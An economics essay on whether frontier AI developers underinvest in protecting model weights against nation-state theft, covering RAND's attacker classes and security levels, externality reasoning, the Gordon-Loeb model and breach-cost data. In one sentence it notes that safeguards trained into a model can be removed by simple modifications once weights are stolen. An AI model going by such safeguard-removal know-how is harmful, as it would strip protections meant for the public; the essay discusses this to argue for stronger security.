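# The market-failure case that AI firms underinvest in security against nation-state attackers

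## Weight theft, foreign states and the claim of market failure

The market-failure case for AI security holds that a company weighing only its own losses from the theft of an AI model will buy less protection than society needs. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model from a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train models at or near the best level of capability, the developer would lose part of its commercial lead. Other people would bear the consequences of whatever the state did with the copy, such as cyberattacks, weapons research or the erosion of a rival's military advantage. Economists reason the same way about factory smoke, which harms people outside the company that produces it.

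### What a thief would take

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts many billions of them until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model.

The research organisation RAND (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that such a copy is valuable because the weights condense everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data and the accumulated improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those prices are out of date, but a thief still avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the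 structure into which the weights fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company that sells access to its model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Safeguards trained into the model offer limited help. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have defeated them with simple modifications to the model. The developer can't recall a stolen copy, and may not know it exists, because the original file stays where it was.

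In distillation, the copier trains its own model on another model's outputs, which it can collect through the ordinary paid service, as US developers accuse Chinese companies of doing. It gains some of the original's abilities without obtaining the weights, and still has to pay for training. RAND counts distillation among its routes of attack, though the economics are clearer if it is kept separate from weight theft. Encryption, guarded buildings and vetted staff protect the weights but do almost nothing to stop a customer from collecting outputs.

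Research secrets are even harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, examines the theft of techniques and design know-how. A thief can use stolen weights at once, whereas a stolen technique helps with building later models, and only if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the method before its publication could have improved every model it went on to train. Such an idea can leak in a conversation at a party. Weights take up terabytes and sit on servers, and few people need to read the whole file, so RAND judged them easier to defend. Weight security is therefore the natural test of whether developers spend enough,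 because weights are what spending is most likely to be able to protect.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

The 2024 study drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security. The researchers used these interviews and published cases to list 38 routes to a model's weights, ranging from unpatched software to bribery, and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class each should defeat.

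| Attacker class in RAND's scheme | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
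| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100, in varied professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

In the third row, RAND grouped insiders with criminal syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same. The grouping is awkward because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a syndicate but already has a pass to the building.

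State-level protection means SL4 or SL5. Moving up from SL3 means defending against different kinds of attack as well as stronger ones. RAND's experts estimated that criminals would have at most a 20% chance of planting an employee through the hiring process at a company with ordinary defences, while a state's top-priority operation would have more than an 80% chance. Their estimates for armed break-ins and for reading stray signals from equipment follow a similar pattern, with lower odds. A theft would cost a state much less than the headline budgets suggest, because intelligence services reuse tools and access they have built over decades. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so such an attack is an ordinary business risk for a company that interests a foreign government.

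The top level is worded cautiously. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. The experts also agreed much less about what states can do than about what criminals can do, so the levels covering state attackers, on which the market-failure case depends, are the least certain. RAND offered the scale as an aid to calibration and explicitly not as a compliance standard.

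Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended the scale to research secrets. Their version has five parallel levels, covers 44 routes of attack and draws on the judgement of 20 experts. A company that wants to protect its techniques must first secure the underlying models at a suitable level and then add further measures. At the top two levels, these include isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and some may be impossible without government help. A developer that aims for these levels must spend more money and accept slower research.

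### The public record of thefts

The earliest cases on the public record are leaks through people who had received the model files legitimately. According to RAND, at least one leading model had leaked irretrievably by 2024, and perhaps a second: a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had distributed its model to approved researchers, and Mistral had shared its model with an early customer. Neither incident involved a foreign intelligence service breaking into a developer.

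The closest later case is a breach at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and customises models for other businesses. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that criminals seeking money got in twice in October 2026, the second time through an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines. They reached billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Two Chinese-language reports say the material included some customers' model weights, which 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls incomplete and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls unfinished. The difference matters because a fragment of a finished model may be useless, while a complete file from a half-trained one may run. Neither report names a frontier developer among the victims. This record therefore contains no confirmed theft of a frontier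 developer's weights by a foreign state.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. Most intrusions by state-grade attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A clean public record is what one would expect whether the defences were working or a careful thief had already succeeded. A count of past losses therefore cannot settle the market-failure case either way, so the case has to rest on the incentives developers face and on inspection of their defences.

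### Market failure, externality and underinvestment

A market failure happens when people and firms, each choosing sensibly for themselves, produce a result that is worse for society than one they could have achieved. This can happen without anyone being careless or malicious.

One common cause of market failure is an externality, a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the person who makes it. When model weights are stolen, the developer bears the private loss, such as lost sales, a shorter lead and embarrassment for its management. The external loss is the damage to everyone else, including harm to national security.

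A developer underinvests in security when it spends less than the amount that minimises the sum of security spending and all expected losses, private and external. Let *s* be security spending, *p(s)* the probability of theft at that level of spending, *L* the private loss and *E* the external loss. A developer that counts only its own costs minimises *s + p(s)L*, while the socially optimal amount minimises *s + p(s)(L + E)*. If extra spending lowers the probability of theft at a diminishing rate, then the socially optimal amount is higher than the developer's for any positive *E*.

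Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and that a $100 million programme would cut the chance of theft by three percentage points. The programme would save the developer an expected $60 million, so a profit-seeking board would reject it, even though it would save society as a whole an expected $300 million.

On this definition, a firm can have weak security without underinvesting. If the same programme cost $400 million, society would also be right to forgo it, even if the weights remained exposed. People can also dispute the size of *E* and, in principle, its sign, because the spread of a technology helps some people and harms others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "highly contested" whether society gains or loses when broad improvements in AI technique spread. The market-failure case is strongest for models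 whose misuse could do grave harm, and it hardly applies to a model that its developer could safely publish.

### The argument in seven steps

The market-failure case runs as follows:

1. Developers bear only part of the loss when someone steals their weights.
2. Market penalties, such as a lower share price or departing customers, do not make up the difference.
3. Rivalry pushes security down, because a developer that slows its work to protect its weights risks falling behind.
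4. One firm's weakness harms others, since a state that wants a frontier model can take it from whichever developer guards it least well.
5. Actual security falls short of what the models call for.
6. The shortfall comes from these incentives and not only from technical limits.
7. Some correction is therefore justified, whether through liability, insurance, mandates or public provision.

The argument rests on the claims that a developer whose weights are stolen bears only part of the total loss, and that markets do not correct for this. Rivalry and the weakest-link problem would make the underinvestment worse, but a single developer with no competitors could still underinvest, so a critic who disproved both effects would weaken the argument without refuting it. The argument would fail if customers and investors punished a theft so severely that the developer bore the whole loss to society.

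Whether security falls short is a factual question, though answering it requires a judgement about how much security a given model needs. The claim that incentives explain the shortfall is easier to challenge. RAND's own list of victims includes US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. If even an intelligence agency with every reason to guard its secrets loses them, some of any developer's vulnerability must come from the difficulty of the task, and changing incentives would not remove that part. Proponents need only show that some worthwhile protection is available and that developers are not buying it.

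The conclusion also requires a remedy that does less harm than it prevents, and the first six steps do not show that one exists. A badly designed mandate could slow useful research and leave the weights as exposed as before.

RAND comes close to the market-failure argument but does not use the language of markets. It warns that sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", and that purely internal decisions are a problem where a company's responsibility extends beyond its own finances. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues more bluntly in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the leading laboratories treat security as an afterthought and cannot withstand state espionage without government help. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012), which is about computer security in general, the economist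 Eli Dourado questioned whether externalities are enough to show that the market has failed.

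## Who bears the loss when a model is stolen

The developer's share of the damage from stolen model weights depends mainly on what the thief does with the copy. A company that used it to open a rival service would take the developer's customers. An intelligence service that kept it secret and used it to break into foreign networks would take no customers, and the owners of those networks would bear the loss.

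### What the developer loses

A theft leaves the original file in place, so the developer can keep running its model on the same servers for the same customers. The theft costs the developer money only through what other people do afterwards and the work of responding.

Lost sales are the most obvious cost. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, describes how Chinese companies could distil a stolen American model into smaller, cheaper ones and offer comparable abilities at much lower prices. A distilled model would also be harder to recognise as stolen than an outright copy.

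The developer also loses part of its lead. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in large language models. If a theft gave a competitor those months, the developer would lose whatever extra it could have charged as the leader, along with its head start on building the next model.

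The developer also has to find out how the thief got in, rebuild the affected systems and perhaps slow its research in the meantime. If the breach becomes public, the developer may lose customers and part of its market value. Brundage points out that the public may never find out, in which case the theft could harm users and national security without directly harming the company's finances or reputation.

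All of these losses can be small when the thief is a state. A foreign military that runs a copied model on its own computers does not undercut anyone's prices, and it has good reason to keep the theft secret. A thief who competed openly with the developer would hurt it most, but states have other uses for a frontier model.

### What everyone else loses

The most immediate external loss comes from misuse of the model without safeguards, and cyberattack is the clearest case. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of software flaws that the makers did not know about, and withheld the model from public release. If someone had copied the weights, withholding the model would not have protected anyone from the thief. The hospitals, utilities and companies that run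 the flawed software would have borne the losses from break-ins, and few of them have a contract with Anthropic that would have let them demand better protection.

Biological weapons are a less certain danger. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, cite exercises in which testers found that language models could help non-experts identify pathogens suitable for an attack. Pan and Cheng treat AI's contribution to chemical, biological and nuclear risk as a global externality comparable to carbon emissions, because neither the producer nor the buyer pays for it. But they are discussing models that anyone can download. A government that stole a model would have reasons to keep it away from terrorists, so a biological attack using a stolen model would probably require a second leak or a non-state thief.

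A state is more likely to want military advantage. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*, from August 2026, describes the use of closed American models through distillation. Stolen weights would give the same users the whole model, and the developer could not cut off their access by closing an account. The main concern in AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) is a model that can automate research. The article argues that if China stole one, the country's energy supply and willingness to build at scale could shift the balance of technological power.

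A theft could also intensify the international AI race. A country that has lost its lead has less time to test its next model before a rival overtakes it. CNAS warns that the wish to stay ahead can make concerns about misuse and loss of control a lower priority. If an accident followed, the harm would reach people in countries that had no part in the race.

Nobody can put a reliable figure on these losses. Pan and Cheng accept that the effects on weapons risk may not be exactly measurable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) summarises security reviews of the two companies that mention potential exposure to "catastrophic misuse", a phrase that describes the danger but doesn't estimate the losses.

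Courts can turn an external loss into a private one by making a firm pay for the harm its weak security caused. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, examined legal cases to gauge roughly how large the external effects of breaches are and how far the law makes firms bear them. Liability is hard to apply to foreign espionage because years might pass between the theft and a cyberattack that used the model, and the victims would have to show that the attackers had used that model and could not have carried out the attack without it.

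It is therefore easy to accept that developers bear only part of the loss, but harder to establish how much the loss to others changes what they ought to spend on security.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

The standard tool for this question is Gordon and Loeb's (2002) model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* of how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan. The model assumes a fixed probability of attack. The firm can spend money to lower the "vulnerability", which is the probability that an attack succeeds. Each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and no finite sum brings it to zero.

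The firm chooses its security spending, *z*, to minimise *z + p(z)L*, the sum of security cost and expected private loss used to define underinvestment. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces its expected loss by one dollar, which is when *−p′(z)L = 1*.

Where that point lies depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb worked through two families of curves. In one of them

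*p(z) = p(0)/(αz + 1)^β*,

where *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is and *β* is at least 1. In the other, the vulnerability falls exponentially as spending rises. For both families they proved that the best amount to spend is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. A firm with an expected loss of $2 billion should thus spend no more than about $740 million, however productive its security team. Beyond that point the remaining risk is either too small or too expensive to remove.

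The 37% is a ceiling, and the best amount to spend is usually well below it, though people often quote it as a rule of thumb for budgets. When *β* equals 1, for instance, the ceiling is 25%, and the firm reaches it only when *αp(0)L* equals 4.

In their exponential family, a firm may do best to spend nothing on an extremely vulnerable asset, because a modest budget would barely reduce the risk. In their example, with $400,000 at stake, spending is worthwhile only if the vulnerability lies between roughly 10% and 70%. With ten times as much at stake, some spending would be worthwhile up to a vulnerability of about 97%. A developer that expects a determined intelligence service to succeed almost regardless of its defenses may therefore sensibly give up on stopping it, even where the larger loss to society would justify an attempt.

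In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended the model to include external losses. Counting these losses raises the ceiling on what society would want the firm to spend by 37% of their expected value. If outsiders stand to lose nine times as much as the firm, the ceiling is ten times as high. The best amount to spend rises more slowly than the ceiling because extra spending brings diminishing returns.

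Gordon and Loeb did not design their model for a case like weight theft. They excluded national assets and catastrophic losses because they assumed that the firm cares only about average outcomes, whereas anyone facing a catastrophe would pay more than the average loss to avoid it. They also assumed that a firm can buy security in small increments without a large initial outlay. The model shows whether an external loss raises or lowers the right level of spending, but a frontier developer can't use it to set a budget.

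### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer that spends *z* billion dollars a year on security faces a yearly theft risk of *0.2/(1 + 10z)*. With no spending the risk is 20%, and the first $100 million cuts it to 10%. A theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion.

The developer chooses its security spending *z*, in billions of dollars, to minimise *z + 2/(1 + 10z)*, where the 2 is its expected loss of $2 billion if it spends nothing. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by a dollar when *(1 + 10z)² = 20*, which gives spending of about $0.35 billion. The total loss is ten times as large, so the spending that minimises the cost to society is found by using 20 in place of 2. The condition becomes *(1 + 10z)² = 200*, which gives spending of about $1.31 billion.

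| | Yearly spending | Yearly risk of theft | Expected private loss | Expected external loss | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | $0 | 20% | $2.0bn | $18.0bn | $20.0bn |
| Developer's choice | $0.35bn | 4.5% | $0.45bn | $4.0bn | $4.8bn |
| Social optimum | $1.31bn | 1.4% | $0.14bn | $1.3bn | $2.7bn |

The developer in this example is careful about security. It spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it, which removes more than three-quarters of the risk and saves outsiders about $14 billion a year in expected losses. But it stops at the point where spending one more dollar would save it one dollar, even though that dollar would also save everyone else nine.

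Raising security further, to the social optimum, would leave the developer about $0.66 billion a year worse off and everyone else about $2.75 billion better off. A board that answers to shareholders would need a reason other than profit to do this.

With this curve, the developer leaves a risk that is *√(1 + E/L)* times the socially optimal one, where *E* is the loss to outsiders and *L* is the developer's own loss. The risk is about 3.2 times the optimal level when outsiders stand to lose nine times as much as the developer, and 1.4 times when they stand to lose the same amount. The developer therefore underinvests even if external losses are not enormous, though by much less.

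At the other extreme, a developer that expected to lose less than $500 million from a theft would spend nothing to prevent it, even if the theft would cost others $90 billion. Because the developer keeps its copy of the model, a state's theft might barely reduce its sales. If so, its private loss could be low enough for it to ignore state attackers altogether.

### When an external loss changes nothing

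An external loss does not always lead to underinvestment. Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962), in *Externality*, separated external effects that leave room for improvement from those that do not. The economics blog Knowledge Problem illustrates the distinction with a gardener whose flowers delight the whole street. Suppose a neighbour offers her $20 to plant more. If she would accept and plant more, the original garden was too small for the street as a whole. If she already has all the flowers she wants and would plant no more, the garden is already the right size, even though the neighbours benefit from it, and the payment would only move $20 from one person to another.

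The same can happen with security if protection is all-or-nothing. In this example, the risk is still 20% and the external loss is still $90 billion, but the only protection available costs $3 billion a year and removes the risk completely. A developer with $10 billion at stake would not buy it, because its own expected saving is only $2 billion, although society's is $20 billion. A developer with $20 billion at stake would buy it, because its expected saving is $4 billion. The external loss is just as large in this second case, but regulation could not improve on the developer's decision, and a subsidy would benefit only its shareholders.

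With these numbers, the developer would pay for the security once its own stake exceeds $15 billion. It underinvests only when the security costs more than the developer would save but less than everyone together would save.

Dourado used this reasoning against the general case for regulating computer security. In one example, which he calls highly stylised, society benefits when everyone can read, pupils learn to read by the sixth grade, and nobody drops out before the ninth. A subsidy would then buy more schooling but no more readers. He argued that owners of power stations and banks would lose enormous sums in a serious attack and so already take most of the precautions worth taking. Albrecht and Rajagopalan made a similar argument about COVID-19 vaccines in *Inframarginal Externalities* (2022). Most of the benefit goes to the vaccinated person, so the benefit to others may not justify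 a universal mandate.

Dourado's argument is correct as economics, but weight security does not fit his schooling example well. In that example, pupils acquire the socially valuable part of their education first. A developer acting in its own interest would instead first protect against criminals, who might demand a ransom or sell the weights, and against employees who might take them to a competitor. Protection against foreign intelligence services is more expensive and would come last, if at all. Since much of the external loss comes from thefts by states, a developer is likely to skip the measures that matter most to everyone else.

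How closely real security resembles the all-or-nothing case depends partly on engineering. A developer that moves its research onto an isolated network bears most of the cost and disruption at once, while monitoring and staff vetting can grow year by year. AI Frontiers describes SL5 protection as "prohibitively expensive for any single company", which, if true, would put its price above even a large private stake. Whether society should want that protection would still depend on the size of the external loss. The high price is not a market failure if the protection is worth less than it costs, though AI Frontiers lists the expense as one.

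### How fast stolen weights lose value

Critics can object that stolen weights lose their value quickly. If a model of the same quality will soon be free to download, a thief gains only a few months' use. There is good evidence that the gap is short. In 2025 The Cipher Brief cited experts who put Chinese capabilities seven to ten months behind American ones. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) cites researchers who say that China's embrace of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is closing the gap with the United States. A House Homeland Security Committee report on Chinese models from November 2026 described their performance as near the frontier.

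A short gap reduces the external loss as well as the private one. If attackers could have used an equivalent free model eight months later, the theft adds only the harm they do in those eight months. But if both losses shrink together, the developer still bears only a fraction of the total. Suppose that quick obsolescence halves the losses in the worked example, to $5 billion for the developer and $45 billion for everyone else. The developer then spends $0.22 billion and leaves a 6.3% risk, while the social optimum is to spend $0.90 billion and leave a 2% risk. The developer's risk is still about three times too high.

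The objection also assumes that the thief takes a model that has already been released. AI Frontiers and The Cipher Brief identify unreleased models as the ones most worth stealing. Developers test and use their models internally for months before releasing them, and keep some back for longer. AI Frontiers cites an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard on problems from a leading mathematics competition months before the company planned to release it. A thief who took such a model would gain the months before its release plus the time competitors then needed to match it. If the model could help with AI research, the thief could also use it to build a successor, and that benefit would outlast the value of the stolen weights.

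A thief who wants a model for cyberattacks may need little more than a few months with it. AI Frontiers suggests that security firms could use a model between its completion and its release to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. An attacker with a stolen copy could look for the same weaknesses while the repairs were still under way.

How quickly competitors catch up may depend on copying. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported a similar warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA about distillation by companies based in China. A state that can distil a model through the developer's paid service has less reason to steal the weights.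 Brundage adds that distilled models do not always match the originals, so some attackers would still want the weights. If developers learned to block distillation, competitors would take longer to catch up and stolen weights would stay valuable for longer.

Even with this reply, the case does not hold for every model. Once free models have matched an old one, stealing it adds little to what anyone could already do, and society has no reason to pay for SL4 or SL5 protection around it. A sensible developer or regulator would relax the safeguards as a model ages and needs less protection.

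### What developers already have at stake

A frontier developer may already have enough reason to guard its model weights, because they are among the most valuable things it owns. Brundage expected training runs to cost more before long than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars. The all-or-nothing example shows that this objection to the market-failure case can succeed completely, because a firm with enough of its own money at risk buys the protection even if it ignores losses to outsiders.

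A developer's private loss from the theft of a model's weights is the resulting fall in its future profits. This could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of the company's value, depending on who the thief is. The loss is different from the value of the weights to the developer, since a company might earn tens of billions of dollars from a model and keep earning most of it after a theft, especially if the thief never competed for its customers. The amount spent on training is also a poor measure of the loss, because a theft does not add to that spending.

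A developer may also underinvest when its private loss is high. If the developer's loss in the worked example rises from $10 billion to $50 billion and the external loss stays at $90 billion, the developer spends $0.90 billion a year and leaves a 2% risk, while the social optimum is $1.57 billion a year and a 1.2% risk. The shortfall is smaller than before but still about $670 million a year.

### Whether theft could do some good

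If a cheap copy takes customers from an American developer, some of the developer's loss is a gain to those customers, who pay less for much the same service. Economists call this a transfer and leave it out when they add up the damage to society. The external loss *E* is therefore the harm to others minus the benefits to buyers. For a harmless model, *E* could be negative, and the developer would then spend more on security than society would want. However, companies that expected to lose customers to copies might invest less in new models, which would harm later buyers.

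The answer also depends on whose losses count. CNAS writes about the interests of the United States, so it would count any military advantage that China gained as a loss. For the world as a whole, part of that advantage is a transfer between countries, and the net loss includes damage from attacks, a greater risk of war and the money both sides spend on the race. Pan and Cheng take the global view and still find a loss, because a biological attack would benefit almost nobody. A government defending its own position therefore has more reasons to want strong security than a neutral observer does, but both would count catastrophic misuse as a loss.

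A more radical objection is that weak security might slow the race to build powerful AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Hot Take* describes a world in which anyone can steal any model. No company could profit from training one and no country could gain an advantage, so few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first to build powerful AI could dominate the rest, and everyone would have a strong reason to race. Better security moves the real world closer to this second case.

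The post also contains the main evidence against its theory that easy theft discourages investment. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, even though states could probably steal from companies like it. Perhaps the investors thought a theft unlikely. They may also have judged that a company would keep most of its profits after a theft, because it would still have its model and its customers. In that case, weak security does little to discourage racing, and the private loss from theft is as small as the market-failure argument requires.

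The post leaves misuse aside, and concedes that anyone mainly worried about it has a much stronger reason to want better security. It also suggests that companies with obviously poor defences might decide not to create dangerous abilities at all. Anthropic's handling of Mythos is evidence against this. The company built the model, discovered what it could do and then relied on keeping it private.

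Theft is a poor way to widen access to a model, even where wider access would do more good than harm. A state that steals the weights has strong reasons to keep them for itself, whereas a developer that publishes them makes them available to everyone, including the people who defend computer networks.

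## What the economics of information security says about underinvestment

A company may have weak security even when a breach would harm nobody outside it. Its customers may be unable to tell good protection from bad, or its managers may misjudge the danger. These problems need different remedies from those for harm to outsiders. Better information can correct a misjudgement, but it doesn't give a company a reason to consider the harm a breach would do to others.

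### Causes other than external losses

Most buyers of software cannot tell how secure it is. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* explains the consequences using the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones ("lemons") are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer facing even odds will offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends money on excellent security cannot charge more for it, because customers will not pay extra for a quality they cannot see.

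Companies can try to prove their quality. *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Investments and the Cost of Capital* suggests that a firm that publishes what it invests in security may look less risky to investors and attract customers who care about their data. Companies can also seek certification, but Anderson had little faith in it. The US government used to evaluate products it would itself rely on, under a scheme called the Orange Book. Under the Common Criteria, which replaced it, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory for the evaluation and can look for the most lenient one. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found none of the evaluations satisfactory.

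Weak security also results when the people who could fix a flaw do not suffer from it. Anderson's best-known example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, but in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) extended the point to computer networks, whose parts belong to people with conflicting interests.

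The cash-machine losses were external because customers bore them. But the same split between who makes the decision and who bears the loss can occur inside a firm. Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be inferior from well-known suppliers, because nobody gets fired for choosing a big name. If the product fails, the company bears the loss, so the problem is a conflict of interest between manager and employer rather than an externality.

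Even a conscientious manager has trouble learning from thefts that nobody notices. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House's economists, notes that companies often miss intrusions by states and that thefts of intellectual property can go undetected for years. The developer in the earlier worked example faces a 20% yearly risk of theft if it spends nothing on security. If its managers noticed only one theft in four and assumed there were no others, they would estimate that risk at 5%. They would then spend $0.12 billion a year instead of the $0.35 billion that would serve the developer best, leaving a true risk of 8.9% instead of 4.5%. If undetected thefts cost the developer nothing, however, ignoring them makes sense from its point of view, and the problem is again that the losses fall on others.

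Rare losses are also easy to discount. Claims Journal (2020) reported on an analysis of data breaches by the research firm Cyentia Institute. The median loss was about $200,000, but the average was $19 million, and three breaches each cost more than $1 billion. A manager who thinks of a typical breach will picture a loss of about $200,000, but the expected loss depends on the average, which is nearly a hundred times higher.

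### Evidence that firms spend too little

The Council estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the American economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. To estimate victims' own losses, it looked at share prices after 290 reported incidents at 186 mostly large companies. The average loss was $498 million and the median was $15 million.

Its argument that companies underinvest rests on harm to others. In 2014 thieves used a supplier's login to enter the payment systems of the retailer Home Depot and stole the details of about 56 million cards. The breach cost Home Depot roughly $300 million. A credit union association's estimate implied that banks and other card issuers spent about $440 million reimbursing customers and replacing cards. The two sums may overlap, because Home Depot later reached a settlement with credit unions, but outsiders' losses seem to have been at least comparable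 to the company's own.

In another of the Council's cases, device manufacturers saved money by neglecting security, and the loss fell almost wholly on others. In 2016 criminals took over internet-connected devices that still had their factory passwords and used them to overwhelm Dyn, which provided technical services to Twitter, Netflix and other sites. Dyn and its clients suffered the outage. Anderson had already described this kind of incentive, quoting the economist Hal Varian's point that a computer owner might happily pay $100 for virus protection but would hardly pay $1 to stop the machine from being used to attack Amazon.

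The Council concluded from such cases that firms "rationally underinvest". It showed that external losses exist and relied on theory to infer underinvestment from them. It did not measure how much firms spent on security or how much risk further spending would have removed. As in the all-or-nothing example, a firm with enough of its own money at stake may buy the right amount of protection even when some losses would fall on others.

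*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms*, by Gordon, Loeb and others, reports a survey of private companies about their security spending. Companies invested more if they treated cybersecurity as an important part of their internal controls over financial reporting, or if they were concerned about a large loss. Both motives relate to the company's own finances, which fits the externality argument. But the paper assumes that private firms tend to underinvest, and its results explain what raises a budget without showing that the budget was too small.

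*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a theoretical model of financial institutions connected so that a compromise at one can spread to others. In the model, the farther a compromise could spread from an institution through the network, the more that institution underinvests. A single figure for underinvestment across an industry would therefore hide large differences between firms.

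*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that chooses both how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defence. A planner who also counts outsiders' losses never deploys more AI than the firm would, and sometimes deploys none where the firm would deploy some. A firm can therefore underinvest in security by leaving too much exposed. For example, a developer that keeps its weights on many servers might do more good by removing some copies than by guarding them all better.

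*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) finds that firms overspend on defences that only divert attackers to others, and underspend on sharing warning signs that would help everyone detect attacks. A firm could therefore spend about the right amount in total, but on the wrong things. All three results are deduced from assumptions, so they cannot show how large the external losses are in practice.

### Romanosky's study of 12,000 incidents

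The main evidence that modest spending makes sense comes from Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at RAND. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarises his analysis of about 12,000 incidents from a private database compiled for the insurance industry. The incidents included thefts of personal data and intellectual property, disrupted services, phishing and privacy violations. He counted the costs of investigation, customer notification, credit monitoring and legal action.

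A typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the victim's annual revenue. Lemos (2016) reported in *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches* that Romanosky compared this with shoplifting and similar "shrinkage", which cost retailers 1.3% of revenue, and online fraud, which cost 0.9%. Romanosky concluded that companies lacked a strong incentive to spend more and that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing", in which case government pressure for more precautions would be unnecessary.

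Newer data are similar. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) covers 69,683 American cyber insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and October 2025, of which 38,181 had recorded losses. Half of those losses exceeded $83,000, a tenth exceeded $920,000 and the top 2.5% exceeded $5 million. Among companies with revenue above $25 million, even the top 2.5% of losses were no more than about 2% of revenue, while at smaller companies the top 2.5% exceeded 7%. The median loss rose by about 80% between 2019 and 2024, compared with about 23% for consumer prices.

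These figures are biased in both directions. Insurers record only the losses a policy covers, which leaves out damage to reputation and anything beyond the policy's limits. But Verizon excluded claims too small to exceed the deductible, and including them would have lowered the median.

### Rational neglect or managers' mistakes

In *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, Schneier (2016) responded to Romanosky's finding by arguing that if breaches cost companies little but cost other people a great deal, low spending on security is evidence of a market failure that governments need to address. The finding is often read instead as good news about security. Romanosky had not measured the cost to other people. He told Lemos that he had left out externalities, reputation and share prices because he wanted to use only documented costs.

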